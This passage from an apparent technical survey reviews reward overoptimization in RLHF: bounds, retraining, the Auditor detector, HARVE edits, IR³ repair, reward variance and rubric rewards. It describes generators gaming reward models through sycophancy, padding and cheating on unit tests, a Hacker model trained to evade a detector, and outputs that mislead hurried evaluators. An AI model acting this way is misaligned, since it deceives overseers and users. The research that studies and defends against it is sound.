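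$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right) e\right] \le \sqrt{\chi^2\,(1 - \rho^2)}$$

where the limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Subtracting the largest possible error from the gain in proxy reward gives

$$\text{gold gain} \ge \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{\chi^2\,(1-\rho^2)}}{\rho}$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, errors can contribute at most 0.6 to the proxy gain. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.375. KL divergence gives no such bound in general, because the chi-squared divergence can be very large even when the KL divergence is tiny.

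Best-of-n sampling shows how conservative the guarantee is. Its chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which follows from the same rank argument as its KL divergence. With $\rho = 0.8$ and normally distributed proxy scores, the best of 16 responses scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, and errors can account for at most 1.62 of that, so the guaranteed gold gain is 0.19. If the errors were also normal, the actual gain would be 1.41. At $n = 25$ no gain is guaranteed, although ordinary reward models often remain useful well beyond that point.

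A developer also needs some gold labels to estimate $\rho$, and has to estimate $\chi^2$ from samples, which is hard for long text. If the log-probability of each token in a 100-token response is on average 0.1 nats higher than under the reference model, the whole response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. A few such responses can dominate the estimate.

If the gold reward is people's judgment, the bound also doesn't account for their mistakes. A generator that persuades hurried evaluators to accept wrong answers would count as a real improvement by that standard.

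### Fresh comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied Christiano and colleagues' idea of continual human feedback to a chat assistant. They updated both the reward model and the generator about once a week with new comparisons.

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the first reward model trains mostly on low-reward outputs, so its scores can be badly calibrated for the better outputs that appear later. Collecting new comparisons adds those better outputs to the training data.

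The lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment illustrate how a new round of labels might help. When 8% of responses contain a list, about 15% of random pairs have a list in only one of the two responses. When half of all responses contain a list, that share rises to 50%. The new labels would therefore be much more informative about whether people want so many lists.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues, described by Eisenstein and colleagues, also gives some idea of how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Bai's team trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, then used one to train the generator and the other to score the result. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the generator moved away from its starting point. The two reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so they probably shared some errors, and the gap may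 understate the reward hacking.

Retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it in the most direct recent test, a four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues (2025). A larger reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment shows how well retraining corrects the proxy's mistakes when the labels are right.

Repeated labeling by people is slow and expensive. The open recipe in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a preference model trained on public datasets to label new outputs. This makes repeated rounds affordable, but the labels can only be as good as the preference model, and a generator could learn to exploit that model over several rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that generators and evaluators that develop together often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

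Fresh human labels also have a limit, because they do not correct errors in human judgment, such as believing that the robot hand had grasped an object when it only appeared to.

### Training a detector

In 2026 several teams tried to find exploits and remove the incentive for them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against a reward model with fixed weights.

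1. A generator called the Hacker trains with PPO to earn high scores from the reward model without being caught by a detector.
2. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. It trains on preferred responses from the preference data and on suspicious outputs from the Hacker, chiefly those that score far above the preferred response.
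3. The two models train in turn. The Auditor also trains on stored examples of older exploits, so that it does not forget them.
4. A new generator then trains with PPO on the reward $r \cdot A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. The Auditor no longer changes.

The team tested the Auditor on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally (0.91 and 0.89 on average). The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a genuine response with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and an exploit at 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula works only if scores are positive. If an exploit scored −3, the same multiplication would raise its reward to about −0.13, so developers first have to convert the scores to a positive scale.

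Beigi and colleagues tested the method with full reinforcement learning on three language models and three known problems: sycophancy, excessive length, and programs that cheat on their unit tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The "retrained reward model" was trained on the Hacker's outputs and then used as an ordinary reward, without an Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Cheating on tests | Programs correct on first try |
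|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on all three problems and kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. The ensemble helped only partly, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Retraining the reward model achieved a large part of the improvement, so finding good examples of exploits seems to matter a great deal, however one uses them. Retraining is also the experiment's closest test of fresh comparisons, although people did not label the new examples.

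The team trained the Auditor on one problem and tested it on all three to see whether it could stop exploits it had not trained on.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating on tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked almost as well on length as one trained on length, and the reverse was nearly true. Results involving cheating on tests were much weaker than the table suggests, because the training in step 4 also includes a KL penalty. Judging by the baselines, this test used Llama-2-7B, for which PPO with a KL penalty and no Auditor gave 57.6% sycophancy, a length of 271 tokens and 47.9% cheating. The Auditors trained on sycophancy and length therefore did no better against cheating than a KL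 penalty alone, and the Auditor trained on cheating added little against sycophancy or length.

The exploits spread more readily. When the team trained the Hacker only to cheat on tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. A defense may therefore have to cover problems that its developers did not see in the training task.

The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't address errors in the preference data. The Auditor's positive examples are mostly responses that people preferred, so it could learn to approve whatever misleads the labelers. Once the Auditor stops changing, it also becomes part of a fixed target, and a long enough training run might produce responses that it wrongly accepts.

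### Editing the reward model

*HARVE* changes only the last layer of a reward model and needs no further training. A conventional reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers $h$ and computes the score as $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start with pairs of a sound response and a flawed one, and keep those in which the reward model prefers the flawed response. For each kind of flaw, they average the difference in $h$ between the flawed and sound responses. This gives one direction per flaw. If $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of $w$ lying along these directions, the edit is

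$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the flawed and sound responses in the pairs used for the edit score equally on average. Above 1, the edit reverses the preference. If the flawed responses were ahead by an average of 0.4 points, an edit with $\alpha = 1.25$ would leave them 0.1 points behind. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each of eight reward models, and all eight values were between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited models penalize the features they used to reward.

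To measure the effect, the team built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs with 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The unedited reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of test pairs overall, but one 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 21% of pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat. Larger models were not reliably better. A 20-billion-parameter model scored the sound answer higher in 80% of pairs, compared with 83% for another model with 3 billion.

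The edit targeted the three or four kinds of professional flaw on which each reward model did worst. On those flaws, it raised the rate of preferring the sound response by 21.1 percentage points, according to the paper's text. The main results table gives an average gain of 24.0 points. Both figures exceed the gain from fine-tuning the reward models on the same examples.

The average gain was only about 1 point on flaws that the edit did not target. Scores rose for five reward models and fell for three, although Liu and colleagues write that all eight improved. These scores had less room to improve because they started higher, but the result gives little reason to expect the edit to protect against a new exploit. Scores on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose by about 5 points on average, but one model gained 20.7 points and another gained none. Liu and colleagues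 also considered RM-Bench when they chose $\alpha$, so it is not a fully independent check.

They did not train a generator against any edited reward model. This is a serious gap, because the benchmark's flawed responses are fixed, while a generator's responses would change during training to raise the score. Removing the reward for missing caveats might only make some other flaw the easiest way to raise it.

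### Repairing a generator after training

The methods above aim to prevent reward hacking, but a developer may discover it only after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to infer what a reward-hacking generator learned to optimize, using only its outputs and those of the model it started from.

One method reconstructs the reward used to train a generator by training a new reward model to pick out the trained generator's response from a set that also contains four responses from the starting model. Like DPO, it relies on the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, which links the reward to the ratio between the two models' probabilities. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals.

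A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks each reconstructed score into contributions from a small number of recognizable features. The team flags any feature whose contribution to the reward is unusually high on known examples of hacking. For a model that wrote too much, this identified 22 features, including repeated points, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In one version of the repair, the generator trains with PPO on the reward minus the flagged contributions.

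This version reduced one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In a separate experiment with a known gold reward, it raised the gold score from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.78 for a KL penalty. The repair therefore worked under full reinforcement learning, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labeled examples of each kind of hacking, so researchers have to identify a problem before the method can find its cause.

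## How results depend on the quality of the reward model, 2024 to 2026

The developers of HARVE judged their edited reward models by how often they scored a sound answer above a flawed one, and most comparisons of reward models use a measure like this. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold standard:

$$\text{accuracy} = P\Big(\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(g(x,y) - g(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

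Here $r$ is the proxy reward, $g$ is the gold reward, and $y$ and $y'$ are two responses to the prompt $x$. Hong and colleagues measured accuracy in this sense on 202 pairs of pictures.

A reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses depends on which models wrote them. Benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, but during reinforcement learning a reward model scores only the generator's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter generator. The one trained only on the generator's own responses was right on 66% of pairs from the generator and 63% of pairs from other models. The one trained only on other models' responses was right on 59% of the generator's pairs and 76% of the others. A benchmark would favor the second reward model, although it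 is less accurate on the responses it would score during reinforcement learning.

### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained 10 reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels in each training set. (This is not the team that studied misleading answers.) They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, for 90 combinations. They then optimized a Llama generator against each reward model, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

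They measured how much of the possible gain each proxy delivered:

$$\frac{G(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - G(\pi_0)}$$

$G$ is the average gold reward, and $\pi_0$ is the starting generator. Of the other two generators, one results from optimizing the proxy and the other from optimizing the gold reward with the same settings. If optimizing the gold reward raises $G$ by 2 points and optimizing the proxy raises it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.75.

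The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results. They also ranked the proxy reward models by their results and recorded the rank of the most accurate one. For PPO, the average of one divided by that rank was 0.52, close to the 0.50 it would be if the most accurate model came second every time.

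They then tried other ways to measure accuracy:

- Testing on the generator's own responses did not consistently help. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO.
- The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs contrasted a very good response with a middling one. For best-of-n, they contrasted a middling response with a poor one. The team's explanation is that PPO optimizes harder, so it depends more on correct scores for the best responses.
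- Matching the type of prompt helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but 0.15 with PPO results.
- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When the team held the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra responses brought PPO no significant advantage.

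The result for the generator's own responses seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' figures, probably because Wen, Lou and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many labels were flipped. A model that was worse on one kind of response was therefore probably worse on all of them. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of response, so the two accuracies diverged. Random flips are also a mild test, as they were in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

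Accuracy would predict much more if the reward model's errors were simple noise. Suppose the gold reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, and let $f$ be the fraction of an apparent gain that is real. The differences in proxy and gold reward between two random responses then have a correlation of $\sqrt f$, and two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin \rho$. Therefore

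$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt f$$

If a reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, half of the apparent gain is real at 75% accuracy and about a fifth at 65%. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculated the same curve numerically and found that some of their best-of-n results lay far from it. Under strong selection, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Independent normal errors cannot make the gold reward fall, so there must have been another kind of error that the accuracy figure did not capture.

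### RewardBench 2

The Allen Institute for AI designed a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), and tested it against results from actual use. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 common tests of language models. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must give the good one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time on these prompts, compared with 50% when there are only two responses.

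The benchmark covers six areas, and the team built the bad responses differently for each. For factuality, they prompted some models to include subtle errors, and kept a response only if two judging models agreed about its accuracy. For precise instructions, they added a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u". For focus, they had a model answer a slightly altered prompt, so that the answer did not properly address the original prompt. The other areas are mathematics, safety and "ties".

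The ties questions have several correct answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers. These questions test for the small, arbitrary preferences that can lead to mode collapse.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, an 8-billion-parameter model from the developer Skywork, scored 84.1% overall but 66.3% on judging whether responses followed precise instructions.

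The benchmark predicted results well for best-of-n sampling. The team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. But choosing among 16 responses is only mild optimization, so this is weak evidence about how well the benchmark predicts results for PPO.

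Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the Tulu model to about the DPO level, as long as they suited it. Benchmark scores roughly predicted the result only at the low end.

Results were much worse when the reward model was mismatched with either the generator or the prompts used in PPO. The larger effect came from training a Tulu generator with a reward model built on a different line of models, such as Llama Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. The other effect came from training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward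 models had one of these mismatches and often failed to improve the generator at all. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful PPO. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to a model from their generator's own line, rather than download the finished reward model. The experiment doesn't explain why it matters that the reward model and generator come from the same line. The team reported each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline, so two reward models with equal results could differ in how soon they lead to overoptimization.

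A reward model's rank on a benchmark can be a poor guide to the results it produces. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, compared its own ranking of reward models with their ranking by results. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the models were used for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 when they were used for PPO. Two other personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

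### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a training algorithm that adjusts a generator in proportion to its rewards also depends on the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

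where $\bar r$ is the average score of the generator's responses to that prompt. Variance depends on the generator as well as the reward model. A reward model that strongly separates two responses adds almost nothing to the variance if the generator hardly ever produces one of them.

Their main theorem says that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time it takes to raise the average reward for some prompt by $\gamma$. Then

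$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the generator before training. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response, and how sensitive the generator's outputs are to its parameters. The bound holds whether one measures the gain in proxy reward or in gold reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer.

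The proof starts from the slope of the average reward with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this slope is at most the square root of the variance times the typical size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The KL penalty adds nothing to the slope at the start, because the generator and the reference model are still identical. So if the variance is low, training starts slowly. Razin and colleagues devote most of the proof to showing that the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low, so the slope stays small for a long time.

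The theorem sets only a minimum time, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) gives a result in the other direction for REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, by showing that the expected improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance. However, this improvement is in the training reward, which may not be what the developer wants.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can make it fast. Their slow example keeps all the scores in the correct order but squeezes them into a tiny interval. Their fast example gives one excellent response a high score and the rest low scores in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, the fast example could be right on only the 99 pairs that include the excellent one, out of 4,950,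 an accuracy of 2%. The proof applies to a simplified generator that stores a separate adjustable number for each response.

### A case with three responses

Suppose a generator of this simplified kind can give three responses, A, B and C, with gold rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. It starts by giving each a third of the time and trains with exact gradients and no KL penalty. A "narrow" reward model scores the responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order. A "wide" one scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it wrongly ranks B above C.

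| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0, 1, 0.9 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.00007 | 0.20 |
| Initial rise in gold reward per unit of time | 0.0011 | 0.050 |
| Final gold reward | 1 | 0.5 |

The average gold reward starts at 0.5. At first it rises 45 times as fast with the wide reward model as with the narrow one, because both reward moving away from A, but the wide one does so much more strongly. In a numerical solution, the gold reward peaks at about 0.64 with the wide model, when it has reached only 0.51 with the narrow one. With further training, the wide model's higher score for B than for C gradually takes effect, and the gold reward falls back towards 0.5. With the narrow model, it eventually reaches 1.

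A developer who stops training early would do better with the wide model. Where training ends depends on which response scores highest, and you can't tell that from accuracy alone. A reward model that scored A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1 would also be 67% accurate, but it would misrank only A and B, so training would still end at C.

### The experiments on variance

To test the theory on language models, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a large reward model, as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the generator and from other models. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 for half of the prompts. The generator was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with RLOO, which compares responses to the same prompt.

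The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward stopped rising sooner when a proxy supplied the reward, and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also let the generator reach the same gold reward with less KL divergence from its starting point.

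The table shows how well three measures predicted the gain in gold reward after one epoch, across the six reward models in each experiment. The last column averages the variance with accuracy on both kinds of response.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on generator's responses | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
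| 1 billion, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion, different fine-tuning data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1 billion, different normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

The 2.8-billion-parameter experiment gives by far the strongest support for variance as a predictor of gold reward. In the other experiments, variance alone was a weak predictor, but variance and accuracy together usually predicted gold reward well. These correlations are estimated from only six reward models, and the artificial low-variance model strongly affects them. Variance was a better predictor of the gain in proxy reward, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98, as expected from a theory about how fast training raises reward.

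In a separate experiment, the team trained six generators against four public reward models. The table gives the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

| Generator | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 1B, supervised | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
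| Llama 3B, supervised | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied with the generator, which is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theory. The benchmark was still useful, since the reward model with the highest score did best for four of the six generators. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every generator and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate on the generators' own responses and mostly produced the smallest gains in gold reward.

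Every combination of generator and reward model raised the gold reward, even when the generator was a Pythia model and the reward model came from the Llama or Gemma family. This suggests the mismatch Malik and colleagues found is not always harmful. But Malik and colleagues measured performance on tests such as mathematics, while the gold standard here was another reward model, which may share errors with the four used in training.

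### Algorithms that rescale rewards

Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts and responses, so that differences in scale would not affect the comparison. Multiplying every score by 10, for example, multiplies the variance by 100 without adding any information. After the division, the total variance is 1, so the reward variance they report is the share that lies between responses to the same prompt. For the gold model it was 0.26, so about three quarters of the variance in its scores was between prompts.

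Differences in average reward between prompts don't help a generator choose a response, and under the Bradley-Terry model they can be arbitrary. A reward model that adds 10 points to every poem has a larger overall standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the useful differences between responses to the same prompt. Part of the measured slowness may therefore come from this choice of normalization. When the team instead divided by the typical spread within a prompt, which removes this effect, variance alone predicted gold reward only weakly (last row of the table of correlations).

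GRPO goes further and divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. In the three-response case, this turns the narrow scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the wide ones into −1.41, 0.82 and 0.59. The gold reward now rises about 1.2 times as fast with the narrow reward model as with the wide one. The theorem assumes no such rescaling, so it doesn't directly apply to the usual form of GRPO.

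The main experiment's results would probably change too. Its low-variance reward model had tiny score differences on half of the prompts, and dividing by each prompt's standard deviation would restore them to full size. Razin and colleagues did not run this test, but they did use GRPO with the public reward models and again found that the best one depended on the generator, although for one of the three generators the differences were within the margin of error.

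That GRPO experiment provides little evidence about variance, because the team apparently drew only two responses per prompt. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in this case gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 1 and the other −1, no matter how far apart the scores were. Only the order of the scores matters, so the relevant measure is the reward model's accuracy on the generator's own responses. For the smaller Pythia model, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in gold reward.

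Rescaling the rewards does not fully solve the problem. Razin and colleagues warn that a low-variance reward gives a weak training signal, which sampling noise can obscure, and that scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise too. In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards did not change their results. Variance also matters again for developers such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute, who have dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

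### Which errors matter

An error can do anything from ruining a training run to speeding it up, according to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest generator they study, each response has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

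Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, the logit of a common, adequate response can rise faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, an adequate one has 0.6 and 49%, and a poor one has 0 and 50%. The average reward is 0.304, so the adequate response's logit at first grows about 21 times as fast as the excellent one's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such a response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the adequate response a score of 0 would help in this example, because only the excellent response's logit would rise.

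Errors in a bad response's score usually have little effect as long as the score stays below the average, because training makes the response less likely anyway. Errors on very rare responses are also harmless at first, but the longer training runs, the rarer the responses must be for this to hold. In a simple case, such responses must start with a combined probability below about one in a million to keep the errors' effect on the output probabilities within 1%. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to one in 24 billion.

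Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by how much they would harm a particular generator. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Differences in harmful errors may explain why reward models that perform similarly in mild tests diverge in training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with two variants, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model. All three performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but under PPO the gold reward soon fell for the two variants. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score. The generator's responses tended to grow longer in training with a 7-billion-parameter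 reward model, but their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

These findings are consistent if the reward model's accuracy limits how good the final result can be, reward variance affects how fast training reaches it, and errors on high-scoring responses determine when further training becomes harmful. The evidence for these three claims is uneven. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model beats a perfectly accurate one. For reinforcement learning with an imperfect reward model, the link between accuracy and the final result is only a measured tendency, and the best achievable result depends more on how the model ranks the top few responses than on how it ranks the average pair.

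The proof that reward variance affects training speed applies to exact gradients without per-prompt rescaling, and experiments have measured the effect in small models trained with RLOO. The effect is still largely untested for the usual form of GRPO.

The claim about high-scoring responses is still a conjecture, though it agrees with Gao and colleagues' explanation of overoptimization and with Wen, Lou and colleagues' finding that pairs with very good responses best predict PPO results. None of these studies tested it directly, which would mean correcting a reward model's errors only on the highest-scoring responses, leaving its overall accuracy and variance nearly unchanged, and seeing whether the peak in gold reward moves.

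## Judging models and written rubrics as the reward, 2022 to 2026

A conventional reward model outputs a score without an explanation, and changing what it rewards requires collecting new comparisons and retraining it. A language model can instead follow a written instruction, such as "choose the less harmful response". Developers first used language models this way to label preference data, and later to supply the reward.

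### Preferences labeled by a model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant to be harmless without human labels of harmful responses. People supplied only a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first phase, a model wrote, criticized and revised responses, and the team fine-tuned it on the revisions. In the second, the fine-tuned model produced pairs of responses, and a model judged which was better. The team trained an ordinary preference model on these judgments and used its score as the reward. The assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. Developers could change the principles without paying for new human labels.

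The survey by Wang and colleagues points out that a reward built this way inherits the blind spots of the labeling model. In the earlier division of errors into model error and human error, the labeling model adds a third term:

$$R^{\text{train}} - R^* = \big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{AI}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{AI}} - R^{\text{human}}\big) + \big(R^{\text{human}} - R^*\big)$$

A larger reward model can reduce only the first term. The other two may partly cancel out, because a model can correctly judge cases that a hurried person gets wrong.

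### From a written judgment to a reward

A generative reward model, such as the one in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), writes a judgment every time the generator needs a score.

1. Before training, another model writes a reference response to each prompt.
2. The generator writes its own response.
3. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, compares them in writing and ends with a verdict.
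4. Software extracts the verdict. The reward is +1 if the generator's response won and −1 otherwise.
5. A response that is much longer than the reference gets −1 whatever the verdict. The limit is 60% longer for short references and falls gradually to 40% for long ones.

PPO then uses this reward like any other. The judge's written reasons affect training only through the verdict, and a narrow win gets the same reward as an overwhelming one. If the generator wins with probability $p$, its average reward is $2p - 1$. Once it beats the reference almost every time, nearly every response gets +1 and the generator has little left to learn from, so the reference responses need to be good.

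### Scoring against a list of criteria

A single verdict leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric specifies it in advance, as a list of criteria for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge mark each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$) and combined the marks with weights $w_j$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

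One of the paper's medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of quantity), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. The table shows scores for two invented answers on four criteria adapted from the paper's rubric. The short answer gives only the right dose. The long one recommends 300 mEq and explains the reasoning well.

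| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first 4 hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose should be only a partial correction | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the patient's acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Warns about the risks of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.0/2.9 = 0.34 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

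The answer with twice the recommended dose gets nearly twice the reward of the short answer, even though the judge made no mistakes. The short answer would come out ahead only if the dose criterion had a weight above 1.9. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets it treat a wrong dose as decisive. This version gave the best results overall.

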